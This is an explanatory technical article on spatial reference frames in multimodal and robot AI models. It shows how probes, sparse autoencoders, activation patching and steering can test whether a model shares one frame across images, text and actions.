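# Shared spatial frames in multimodal and embodied AI models

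## What a spatial frame is and what it would mean to share one

A spatial frame, or reference frame, is a coordinate system, with an origin and a set of axes, for stating where things are. A cup on a table has one set of coordinates relative to a camera, another relative to the robot that will pick it up, and a third relative to the corner of the room. People switch between such descriptions easily, as when they reach in the dark for a glass they saw before the light went out. AI models that combine images, words and movement have to do something similar. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, a network that chooses movements, built on a VLM. Navigation agents steer a simulated or real body through buildings. All of these systems receive information about position in one form (pixels, a sentence, the angles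 of a robot's joints) and output it in another. Researchers have begun to ask whether they do this through a shared frame, meaning a single internal code that represents positions from both pictures and sentences and is used to produce both answers and movements.

### Five frames and one cup

A camera frame has its origin in the lens, and its axes point right, down and straight ahead. A body frame has its origin in the agent's body and turns with it. A robot arm's controller calculates in a base frame, which has its origin where the arm meets its mount. These frames are viewer-centred, or egocentric, because they are attached to whatever is looking or acting. A world-centred, or allocentric, frame stays fixed to the room as people or robots move through it. An object-centred frame takes its origin and axes from an object or person in the scene. For example, "in front of the stove" usually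 means on the side with the oven door, wherever the speaker stands.

The neuroscientists O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) used a billiard table to show how spatial descriptions depend on the choice of frame. A viewer on one side of the table sees the red ball to the left of the blue one, and after walking to the opposite side sees it to the right. The balls have swapped sides in the viewer's frame, but in the frame of the table and the room only the viewer has moved.

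Converting a position from one frame to another takes a rotation and a shift. If p is a point's position in the old frame, written as three numbers, its position in the new frame is

p' = Rp + t

Here t is the position of the old origin in the new frame, and R is a 3 × 3 matrix whose columns give the directions of the old axes in the new frame. A displacement is the difference between two positions, so t cancels and only the rotation is needed: Δp' = RΔp. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this for robot arms, which mostly receive commands as small displacements.

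A camera also flattens three dimensions into two. In the standard pinhole model, a point at (X, Y, Z) in the camera frame appears at a horizontal distance u = fX/Z and a vertical distance v = fY/Z from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Dividing by the depth Z loses information, since a point at (2X, 2Y, 2Z) appears at the same pixel.

Suppose a cup is 20 cm to the right of a camera's line of sight, 10 cm below it and 1 m ahead, so its camera coordinates are (0.20, 0.10, 1.00) in metres. With f = 500, the cup appears 100 pixels to the right of the image centre and 50 below it. The camera directly faces a robot arm across a table. In the arm's base frame, x points forward, y to the robot's left and z up, and the camera is at t = (1.50, 0, 0.20). The camera's right is the robot's left, both share the same down direction, and the camera's forward direction points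 back at the robot, so the rows of R are (0, 0, −1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The formula gives x = 1.50 − 1.00 = 0.50, y = 0.20 and z = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, which places the cup 50 cm ahead of the arm's base, 20 cm to the left and 10 cm up.

If somebody knocks the camera and it turns 5° to its right, the cup moves left in the image and its camera-frame coordinates change, but its coordinates in the arm's base frame stay the same. If somebody instead remounts the arm 5 cm further to its left, the cup's base-frame coordinates change and the image of the cup does not. The table adds a world frame, with its origin where the arm first stood.

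| | Image (u, v), pixels | Camera frame, m | Base frame, m | World frame, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (100, 50) | (0.20, 0.10, 1.00) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) |
| Camera turns 5° to its right | (55, 49) | (0.11, 0.10, 1.01) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) |
| Arm moves 5 cm to its left | (100, 50) | (0.20, 0.10, 1.00) | (0.50, 0.15, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) |

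Words like "left" and "right" add another difficulty because their meaning depends on the frame. The cup is on the right of the picture but on the robot's left. *MotorMind* (2026), a system in which a general-purpose VLM picks a robot's next movement, addresses this by defining the frames in the prompt. Under these definitions, "left" and "right" in the task description are not directions for the arm to move, and directions in the model's output are relative to the robot's base. The prompt also states that a target on the right of the image may not require the action "right".

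### Where position enters and leaves the models

Most recent VLMs have the three parts that *OpenVLA* (2024) describes: a visual encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each into a vector. The projector maps these vectors into the language model's input space, where they line up with the vectors for pieces of text. Both kinds of vector are called tokens. Attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, does not account for order or place by itself, so designers add a position code. The usual one, rotary encoding, rotates the vectors that tokens use to attend to each other by an angle proportional to each token's position, so attention depends on the distance between two tokens. As *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the plain version numbers text and image tokens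 in a single sequence, whereas the multimodal version gives them separate coordinates for time, height and width. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a full design of this kind. Its encoder uses two-dimensional rotary and absolute position codes, its projector merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, and features from three levels of the encoder go straight into the first three layers of the language model. All these position codes count rows and columns of the picture, so the network has to compute depth, and every frame other than the camera's, itself. A VLM outputs positions as text, either as a word such as "left" or as coordinates in digits.

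A VLA starts from such a model and trains it further on recordings of robots at work. The VLA in *OpenVLA* outputs seven numbers per step for the gripper's shift, rotation and opening. Its designers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and replaced the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary with these bins, so the network outputs movements as tokens, just as it does words. Many newer VLAs have a separate action expert, which starts from random noise and refines it in a few steps into a short run of continuous movements. In *VLAFlow* (2026), this expert never processes the images itself. It works from what the VLM has stored at several of its layers, so any information it has about the cup's position must come from there. *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (2025) points out that robot datasets usually record actions as joint commands or as gripper poses in the base frame, while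 the images are in the camera's frame. The policy has to relate the two without receiving R or t as input. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe the camera-to-base transform as a hidden variable that ends up entangled in the weights.

Most VLAs also receive the robot's state, meaning its joint angles or the pose and opening of its gripper, which can enter the model at very different points. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares five routes inside one VLA, π0.5. One route turns the state into about 66 text tokens in the prompt, and it is the only route on which numbers in the base frame pass through the same embedding space as language. Other routes feed the state to the VLM as continuous vectors or pass it directly to the action expert. The state mixes frames, since the gripper's pose is in the base frame and the pose of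 the robot's mobile base is in the world frame. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, the policy succeeded in 54.6% of attempts without state and 57.7% with the best version that used it. The small gain suggests that the cameras already supply most of what the policy needs to know about its own arm, at least on these tasks.

Navigation agents can be much simpler. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without cameras to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. At each step the agent receives an observation o_t containing the goal's coordinates and its own current position and heading, all in a frame set by its starting pose and fixed for the episode. A recurrent network (an LSTM) combines this with its memory from the previous step, a pair of vectors h and c with no built-in spatial layout: (h_t, c_t) = LSTM(o_t,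 (h_{t−1}, c_{t−1})). The agent then takes one of four actions: go forward 25 cm, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, or stop. Here too the input and output are in different frames, because the goal's coordinates are fixed relative to the building while "turn left" is relative to the agent's body. To choose well, the network has to do the equivalent of subtracting the agent's position from the goal's and rotating the result by the agent's heading. The agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes.

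### The question in neuroscience

Neuroscientists studied spatial frames in animals for decades before anyone built such models. O'Keefe and Nadel started from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving rats whose activity varies with the animal's location. In their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, which their 1979 article summarises, they argued that the brain holds several egocentric spaces and one space that stays still while the body moves. This cognitive map consists of representations of places, linked by the distances and directions between them, which the animal learns from its own movements as it explores. They contrasted it with route strategies such as "turn right 90° at the corner". An animal with a map can take any available route and head for places it cannot perceive. One using a route strategy may behave just like it until something blocks the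 path, so the behaviour of a trained animal or network on familiar ground is little evidence of which spatial frame it uses.

The idea that senses and limbs might share a frame has a separate origin in work on the posterior parietal cortex, a region between the brain's sensory and motor areas. Cohen and Andersen (2002), in *A common reference frame for movement plans in the posterior parietal cortex*, reviewed evidence that a significant proportion of neurons in two areas there convert the signals that guide movement into one common frame. This frame is centred on the eye and modulated by signals about the position of the eyes, head, body or limbs. They suggested that a common frame could ease communication between areas that control different effectors, such as the eye and the arm, and could efficiently represent targets detected by different senses. The frame they proposed is centred on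 the viewer, so a shared frame need not be a map of the room.

Later recordings complicate this picture. Caruso, Pages and colleagues (2021), in *Compensating for a shifting world*, compared three brain areas in monkeys that turned their eyes towards lights and sounds. Many neurons were hybrid, fully anchored to neither the eye nor the head. Visual and auditory signals had a similar eye-centred format only in the last of the three areas, the superior colliculus, and only around the time of the eye movement. *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions* calls codes "intermediate" when their reference point lies between body parts or between places in the surroundings. An artificial network could also have mixed codes, or have a common code in only a few of its layers.

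### Three conditions for a shared frame

A model has a shared frame in the full sense only if it meets three conditions, and it can meet some without meeting the others.

A spatial frame can be shared across modalities. A photograph of a cup to the left of a plate and the sentence "the cup is to the left of the plate" would then produce the same code for the cup's position. Brain researchers can test for this directly using cross-classification. In *Flexible Reference Frames for Grasp Planning in Human Parietofrontal Cortex*, people planned grasps towards targets that they either saw or felt. The researchers trained a classifier to tell left targets from right ones using brain activity from one modality, then tested it on activity from the other. Success suggests that the code does not depend on the sense involved.

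It must also be possible to re-express the code when the camera, the body or the imagined observer moves, as p' = Rp + t does for coordinates. The network need not multiply matrices, but its code for the cup has to change as that formula requires. Bui, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Meets Space*, a survey of spatial reasoning in AI agents, treat conversion between egocentric and allocentric maps as a separate module and see current agents' reliance on pretrained models as an obstacle to it. Movement is also needed to identify which frame a network uses. As long as the camera, arm and table all stay still, the cup's pixel position and depth determine its base-frame position and vice versa, so no measurement can show which one the network encodes. The experimenter has to move one thing and see what the code follows. *Position- and scale-invariant object-centered spatial localization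 in monkey frontoparietal cortex* used this approach with monkeys, which had to find a reach target relative to an object that could appear at either of two places on a screen. A neuron with an object-centred code should respond to the target's place on the object, wherever the object is.

Finally, the model's answers or movements have to depend on the code. Researchers often look for positions with a linear probe, a linear map trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. But a probe may recover the cup's position from activations that don't affect the output. To show that the model uses those activations, researchers have to intervene on them, for example by copying in activations from another run and checking whether the behaviour changes to match (activation patching).

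In the cup example, a model could satisfy one condition and fail the others. Suppose a VLM has a single internal direction for "left in the picture" that both photographs and captions activate. Asked what a person across the table would see, it still answers "left", and it bases its everyday answers on where cups usually stand in its training pictures, not on this direction. This model meets only the condition that the modalities share a code. A robot policy might instead have learned to turn the pixel position (100, 50) directly into a reach to the robot's left. Changing its code for pixel position sends the arm elsewhere, so the policy uses the code. But a typed instruction that the cup is half a metre ahead doesn't affect that code, and the arm misses after the camera is knocked. In a different robot, part of the network might track the cup in base coordinates however the camera turns,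 while the action expert uses other features. A probe could decode the cup's position accurately from that part of the network, but text can't change this signal and the robot's movements don't depend on it.

### Predicting how a robot fails

The frame a policy relies on determines which disturbances will make it fail and in which direction it will miss. If a policy has memorised the camera-to-base transform of its training set-up, its errors can be predicted from the table above. After the camera turns 5°, the policy applies the old R and t to the new picture and reaches for (0.49, 0.11, 0.10), about 9 cm too far to the robot's right. After the arm moves 5 cm, the picture of the cup is unchanged, so the policy still reaches 20 cm to the left and ends up 5 cm too far left. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses real policies in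 these terms. By its figures, a 5° turn moves the target by 21 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide, while a 5 cm offset of the base hardly alters the view from an external camera but changes the correct movement by the full 5 cm. A camera on the wrist can reduce such errors, because its view of the object does not depend on where the external camera stands.

Moving the camera can sharply reduce a policy's success rate. Li, Jiang and colleagues report that the policy π0 fell from 65.3% success to 6.3% after a 15° camera rotation, and in *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) the policy X-VLA fell from 68.2% to 1.3% when the experimenters moved the camera before the start. An average success rate does not show which frame caused the failures, and even a good view of the arm may not be enough to tell. If the camera and arm both slide 5 cm to the robot's left, the arm looks the same to the camera, but the cup is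 now in a different place relative to the arm. Li, Han and colleagues show that, in general, the arm's appearance determines only the transform between camera and base, and that many combinations of camera and base shifts produce the same transform but require different movements. To tell these combinations apart, a robot needs a reference fixed in the world, such as the stationary parts of the scene.

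The choice of frame can also prevent a benchmark from detecting a failure. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, expresses the robot's state and actions in world coordinates. When the simulated robot's base is moved, the object's position and the gripper's reported pose stay the same in that frame, so the old movement still reaches the target. Real robots have no such frame to report in, so a policy that passes this test with a displaced base can still miss the cup by 5 cm on an actual table. Li, Han and colleagues therefore rewrote the test in base coordinates.

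## How a frame is found inside a model, and how its use is tested

A network computes an activation for every token at every layer. Each activation is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use. Researchers record activations to find codes for position, and alter them to test whether the model's behaviour depends on those codes.

### Probes and their controls

To build a linear probe for the cup's position, an experimenter shows the model many scenes with the cup in different places and records one activation h per scene, always from the same layer and kind of token. The probe predicts the position as

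p̂ = Wh + b

where the experimenter chooses the matrix W and the constant b to minimise the summed squared error ‖p − p̂‖² over the scenes. For a category such as "left" or "right", logistic regression turns a weighted sum w·h + b into a probability. Papers usually score position probes by R², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the true positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average position scores 0.

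A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained both types of probe on a language model that read sentences such as "The cup is above the table". The linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly and matched the nonlinear ones. When only the nonlinear probe succeeds, it is harder to tell how much of the relation was already in the model and how much the probe computed. For this reason, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines readability relative to a class of probes and a tolerated error, and a claim that a network "encodes" a position is incomplete unless it specifies both.

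A probe with thousands of weights can also score well by recognising scenes. *SpaRRTa* (2026), a benchmark for vision encoders, notes that training and test images from one environment may share background, lighting and layout even if no image appears twice. The usual remedy is to hold out whole scenes. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) probed a VLM for the spatial relation between a construction worker and an excavator, using 355 pairs of images (710 in total) and never splitting a pair between training and test. *SpatialProbe* (2026) goes further and trains its probes on objects and shapes that never occur in the test questions.

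Even on held-out scenes, a probe's score can overstate how well it reads positions within a scene. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested probes on a robot policy in simulated houses that were not in the probes' training data. The probes read the position of the object to be picked up with an R² of 0.75, but table height differs between houses, so telling a high table from a low one raises the score. Subtracting each scene's average position lowered R² to 0.57. For the gripper's position, R² stayed at 0.92.

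Random labels show how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on labels that have no relation to the property. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe seemed to read object colours from six language models, with the right colour among its top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. The control probe did as well or better for every model, which is unsurprising given that there were only about eight colours. Selectivity can also vary within one model. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned each question in a visual test a random answer from A to D. Probes did over 25 points better on real answers than on random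 ones at the position where the model produces its answer, but under 10 points better at another position, which feeds internal vectors back into the model.

An input-only baseline tests whether the network has added anything to its input by fitting the same probe to something simpler, such as pixel colours or the row and column of an image patch. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) also describes baselines that use a copy of the network with random weights. In the robot study in simulated houses, researchers could read from the policy a map of which parts of the table the target object occupied. The same readout did just as well when they gave it only the target's three true coordinates, so the map contained nothing beyond one object's position and was not evidence that the policy holds a map of its workspace.

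A probe's result can also be misleading when a scene always comes with the same instruction. If a robot always fetches ketchup in one kitchen and milk in another, a probe for the requested object may only be detecting the kitchen. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) avoids this by pairing each of ten scenes with six instructions, while the objects and the robot's starting state stay the same.

### Why a fixed camera hides the frame

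None of these controls can identify the frame. Suppose a probe recovers the cup's position in the camera frame, p̂_c = Wh + b. As long as the camera and the arm stay where they are, R and t in the conversion p_b = Rp_c + t are constants. Substituting the probe's output gives

p̂_b = R(Wh + b) + t = (RW)h + (Rb + t)

This is another linear probe on the same activation, with weights RW and constant Rb + t, and it gives the position in the arm's base frame. Its error is p̂_b − p_b = R(p̂_c − p_c). Rotating a vector does not change its length, so the two probes' errors have the same length in every scene.

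In the cup example, the true camera coordinates are (0.20, 0.10, 1.00) and the true base coordinates are (0.50, 0.20, 0.10). Suppose the camera-frame probe outputs (0.22, 0.09, 1.03), which converts to (0.47, 0.22, 0.11) in the base frame. Both readings are 3.7 cm from the true position. More scenes or a more flexible probe would not help distinguish the frames, because the two sets of labels contain the same information.

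The experimenter therefore has to move the camera, the robot's body and the object independently. Suppose a probe trained on the original set-up with base-frame labels decodes the cup's position perfectly, and the experimenter then freezes its weights. The table shows what the probe would output after each move, depending on which frame the network uses to encode position. The world frame again has its origin where the arm first stood.

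| Change from the start | If the code is in the camera frame | If the code is in the base frame | If the code is in the world frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) |
| Cup moves 5 cm to the robot's left | (0.50, 0.25, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.10) |
| Camera turns 5° to its right | (0.49, 0.11, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) |
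| Arm moves 5 cm to its left | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.15, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) |

Moving only the cup gives the same reading whether the code uses the camera frame, the base frame or the world frame. Turning the camera reveals a camera-frame code, but distinguishing the base frame from the world frame also requires moving the arm.

In practice the probe's reading may match none of the columns, because a new camera angle can change the activations in ways not covered by the probe's training data. A safer design trains new probes on many combinations of camera, body and object positions, and compares how well they predict each frame's coordinates in held-out scenes. These positions must vary independently. If the cup always stands near the gripper, a probe that appears to read the cup's position may be reading the gripper's. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action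 Models* combined five object placements with ten arm poses in each of 945 scenes, so that the horizontal position of either explained at most 2% of the variance in the other's. This separates the object's position from the gripper's. But the policy's external camera has a fixed view of the workspace, so a code in that camera's frame would fit the base-frame labels just as well.

If the camera shifts without turning, a linear probe can output a base-frame position that the network never computed. The network only needs to store the cup's camera-frame position and the camera's offset t separately, and the probe can add them. Turning the camera makes this harder because the rotation R then varies and multiplies the position, and a linear probe cannot multiply two stored quantities. The turns have to be large, though, because a 5° turn shifts any cup that is about 1 m away by roughly 9 cm, and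 a linear probe can still approximate this well by adding a fixed amount per degree. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, so its success in the base frame is weaker evidence that the network computed the position.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what the experimenter has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the version that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use, an encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

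f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ α_i u_i, with α_i = γ_i f_i(x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. Each u_i is a direction of length 1, and γ_i sets its scale. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ α_i

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. There are more features than numbers in the activation, so quantities that share the same numbers may separate into different features.

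The features come without names, and in earlier work someone named each one by looking at the inputs that activated it most strongly and writing down what they had in common. Ahmed and colleagues use a rule instead. They list possible concepts in advance and count a feature as firing when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. For each concept they then calculate precision, the share of firings during which the concept is true, and recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. If a feature fires on 200 frames, and the cup is to the robot's left in 190 of those and in 1,000 frames overall, precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.19. A feature gets a name only if both exceed a minimum, and keeps it only if they do so again on new episodes, with no single episode supplying too many of the firings.

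A spatial name found this way is still ambiguous between reference frames. When the camera faces the arm, "on the right of the picture" and "to the robot's left" are true of the same images, so they get identical scores. SAEs are also built on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction, but a position has three dimensions, and an SAE may split it among features that each cover part of the table.

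### Transferring a probe between modalities

Brain researchers use cross-classification to test for a code shared between senses. The same method works in a network, with a probe as the classifier. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) applies it to object categories in vision encoders, using photographs and images of written words. It averages transfer from photographs to words and from words to photographs, then compares the result with accuracy within each modality. In CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, transfer appeared only in the deepest layers, after the network could already recognise both photographs and words. In DINO and MAE, which learned from images alone, transfer stayed near the baseline.

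A failed transfer means little if the probe doesn't work in its own modality. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) therefore required each probe for left and right to score above 0.60 on held-out examples of its own type before drawing any conclusion about transfer. The paper also trained its probes on differences between paired images, such as a photograph of one object to the right of another minus a photograph of it to the left. Subtraction removes whatever the two images have in common, including a constant offset between modalities.

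A probe can also transfer for reasons other than a shared spatial code. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers applied a left/right probe to vertically arranged objects, counting "left" as "above". The probe classified only 60% of them correctly, yet strengthening its direction in the activations corrected a third of the model's errors, far more than random directions did. The researchers suggest that both axes share a component for "first" and "second". The same component could make a probe transfer from pictures to sentences, since "the cup is to the left of the plate" mentions the cup first. Adding sentences such as "the plate is to the right of the cup", which mention the right-hand object first, would separate order of mention from position.

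### Patching, steering and projecting out

Information can stay readable after a network has stopped using it. In the simulated-house study, a probe on the policy's VLM predicted the gripper opening the policy would command, with an R² that reached 0.86 by layer 20 and stayed high in later layers. But by layer 28, editing the activations reversed the gripper command no more often than a control edit did.

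Activation patching needs two runs. In the source run the cup is on the left and in the target run it is on the right. The experimenter copies an activation from the source run into the same place in the target run, lets the network finish, and checks whether it answers "left". Copying a whole activation also transfers everything else in it, such as the colour of the cup. A narrower version, the interchange intervention, copies only part of it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a formula that can be written as

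ĥ = T⁻¹[(I − D) T h_target + D T h_source]

Here T rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and the matrix D selects the few that are supposed to hold the position. The score is the share of trials in which the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

Patching can test all three conditions for a shared frame, and the choice of source determines which one is tested. If the source is a sentence and the target is a photograph, a predictable change in the answer shows that the model uses a common code for both. If the source differs from the target only in camera orientation, copying a base-frame code should leave the robot's reach unchanged, while copying a camera-frame code should move the arm about 9 cm to one side. Later sections describe experiments that inject positions into VLMs and robot policies.

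Steering adds a vector instead of copying one:

h' = h + αv

The vector v might be a probe's weights, or the average activation for cups on the left minus the average for cups on the right. The size of the push is set by α. Since any large push can disturb the output, the experimenter repeats the test with random vectors of the same length. Only the spatial vector should move the answer in the predicted direction. Ahmed and colleagues do the equivalent with SAEs, holding a feature at a high value and comparing its effect with that of random features of equal magnitude.

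Projecting a direction out removes information. For a probe direction w,

h' = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

after which the probe reads the same value for every scene. If the model depends on this direction, its spatial answers should get worse, and by more than after removing a random direction. If nothing changes, the network may have a second copy. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the researchers removed directions one at a time, training a new probe after each removal. Removing 32 directions that carried the gripper's distance from a far object reduced the R² for far distances from 0.84 to almost zero, but for distances under 15 cm it was still 0.71. Unchanged behaviour is therefore evidence against use only if a newly trained probe can no longer find the position either.

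### How a successful intervention can mislead

Interventions can put a network into states that no input would produce. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case. If all activations of a class lie within a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of an activation at the far right with the vertical coordinate of one at the top gives a point √2·r from the centre, outside the circle. The same problem arises for almost any shape. Grant and colleagues also found that averaged difference vectors, SAE reconstructions and interchange interventions all moved the activations of real language models away from their natural distribution.

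Such a state can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network does not normally use. In another of their examples, a small network chooses class A when the sum of three units is positive. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only if the result is above zero. Natural inputs never activate it, because the result is zero for class A inputs, such as (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and negative for class B inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit's result is now 0.5 and the other two units are off, so the network chooses A because of the third unit alone. When the researchers moved the altered activation back into the range of natural class A activations, the effect disappeared.

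Some departures are harmless, because the next layer ignores certain directions entirely. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, offers a check. It estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of normal activations and calculates the distance of an altered activation a from them:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

By default it flags values above 2, and treats a flagged change as suspicious if it also has a sizeable effect on the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes moving activations along the curved surface where they naturally lie, instead of pushing them in a straight line. The coordinate map T must also be constrained because, according to work summarised in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. A successful interchange with such a map would provide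 no evidence about the network.

An edit made close to the output may simply replace an answer the network has already computed. Tehenan and colleagues added vectors for six spatial relations at the last token, just before the model named a direction. The answer matched the added vector in 74.3% of 600 trials, including every trial for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They conclude that the model uses its spatial representation when it generates text, but the same results would be expected if the vectors simply made the words "above" or "left" more likely. To distinguish these explanations, one could add the vector earlier, while the model is still reading the description, and ask a question that requires the position without naming it, such as which object lies between two others.

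### Why robots need more than one forward pass

When a VLM answers a question, the experiment is over after one pass through the network, or one pass per word of the answer. But a robot's movement changes what its cameras see next. If an edit sends the arm 2 cm off course, the next image shows the error and the policy may correct it. Researchers therefore have to repeat the edit each time the policy plans a new movement, and observe the full rollout (one complete attempt at the task).

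The feedback can also reverse the expected direction of an edit's effect. Editing the policy's estimate of the cup's position should send the gripper towards the new estimate. Editing its estimate of the gripper's own position should do the opposite, because a gripper that seems too far left has to move right. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports this effect for the angle of the wrist. A single edit turned the planned movement about a third of a degree in the opposite direction for each degree added. Repeating the edit at every step turned the wrist back by 1.0 to 1.3 times the added angle. A test of whether the wrist follows the edit would have counted this as a failure, although the policy was clearly using the angle.

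Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, build the effect of actions into the definitions of probing and steering. Let x be the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, λ(x) the policy's internal representation of it, and u a planned sequence of actions. F_u(x) is the state after those actions, and ψ is any measurable quantity, such as the cup's height. The quantity admits linear probing if, for every state and action sequence,

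ψ(F_u(x)) = ⟨λ(x), γ_ψ(u)⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. An ordinary probe has one fixed set of weights and reads the current value. Here the weights γ_ψ(u) depend on the action, and the probe predicts the value after it. The quantity admits linear steering in state x if there is a direction λ_ψ(x) such that the expected value of

ψ(F_u(x)), with u drawn from π(· | λ(x) + αλ_ψ(x)),

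never decreases as α increases, where π is the part of the policy that chooses actions. The direction may differ from state to state, because the same movement can lift a cup in one place and knock it over in another.

One of their examples is a vehicle that drives at speed v and turns at rate ω. For small headings θ, its sideways position after a manoeuvre is

p_y + θ ∫v dt + ∬ω(t₁)v(t₂) dt₁dt₂, with t₁ before t₂

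The terms are its current sideways position, its heading times the distance driven, and the effect of turning before driving further. The vector (p_y, θ, 1) comes from the state and the integrals come from the action, so for a known action the prediction is linear in the representation. The full set of such integrals, over every combination and order of the controls, is called the signature of the action in mathematics.

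Their existence theorem generalises the example. For any finite list of quantities and any error tolerance, there is a finite-size representation from which all of them can be predicted in this way, with weights that depend linearly on the action's signature. The theorem requires smooth physics, bounded controls that enter the equations of motion linearly, and a short enough time span. The proof constructs the representation from the equations of motion.

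The theorem does not prove that training produces such a representation, that a representation of practical size is accurate enough, or that a policy would use it. Strictly speaking, the smoothness condition excludes hard contacts, such as a gripper closing on a mug. The theorem also does not single out one frame, since the cup's camera coordinates and its base coordinates are equally valid choices of ψ. A second theorem guarantees that the probe's own direction will steer the policy, but only for an idealised policy with an exact probe.

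Jeong and colleagues then tested a trained model, OpenVLA-OFT, on a simulated task in which a robot places two mugs on two plates. They recorded the activations that the action head, the final part of the network, converts into eight successive movements. They ran 32 alternative movement sequences from each of 404 states. An ordinary probe read the white mug's current height with an R² of 0.96, but the same reading predicted the height after the movement with an R² of only 0.64. Adding the action-dependent part raised this to 0.95. Nonlinear probes did little better.

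The steering test compared several directions of equal length in 140 held-out states, covering seven quantities such as the height of a mug and its distance from its plate. The direction that worked was derived from how a change in the activations would alter the head's movements and how, according to the probe, those movements would alter the quantity. It shifted the quantity steadily in the intended direction in 138 states, with a typical difference of 9 to 13 mm between the strongest pushes either way. Random directions had typical effects of under 2 mm. The ordinary probe's direction often had the opposite of the intended effect. For example, using it to push towards "the white mug is closer to its plate" moved the mug away in all 20 states, typically by 11 mm.

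They also repeated the edit at each of six successive plans, over 2.4 seconds. The gripper ended 9 cm from the white mug when the edit pushed towards it, 11.8 cm away without a push, and 20 cm away when the edit pushed in the opposite direction. When they made the other mug the target, the robot still went to the white one first, though its path bent by a few centimetres.

The failure of the ordinary direction is strong evidence that being able to read a position from a policy does not guarantee being able to control the policy through it. The success of the other direction is weaker evidence that the policy uses a code for the mugs' positions. Jeong and colleagues calculated that direction from the action head itself and applied it at the last step before the movement, so it may work by altering a movement that the network has already chosen. The test also covers only one task. It cannot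 identify the frame because it varies the layout of the objects but not the pose of the external camera or the base.

### What each method can show

The table applies these points to the three conditions for a shared frame.

| Method | Do modalities share the code? | Does the code change correctly when the camera or body moves? | Does behaviour depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or nonlinear probe | No, if trained and tested on one modality | Yes, if camera, body and object vary independently; no, if the camera and body are fixed | No |
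| Sparse autoencoder | Partly, if the same feature fires for matching pictures and sentences | Only with the same independent variation | Only if holding the feature at a high value changes behaviour and random features do not |
| Transfer of a probe between modalities | Yes, if the probe works in its own modality and word order cannot explain the result | No | No |
| Activation patching | Yes, if activations from a sentence change the response to a picture as predicted | Yes, if the source and target differ only in the pose of the camera or body | Yes, if activations stay in their normal range and the edit comes before the answer |
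| Steering | Yes, if a vector found in one modality works in the other | Only if repeated with the camera and body in different poses | Yes, if random vectors of equal length have no such effect, with the same limits as patching |
| Projecting a direction out | Partly, if removing a direction found in text harms answers about pictures | No | Yes, if the harm exceeds that of removing random directions; no effect is inconclusive if a new probe still finds the position |
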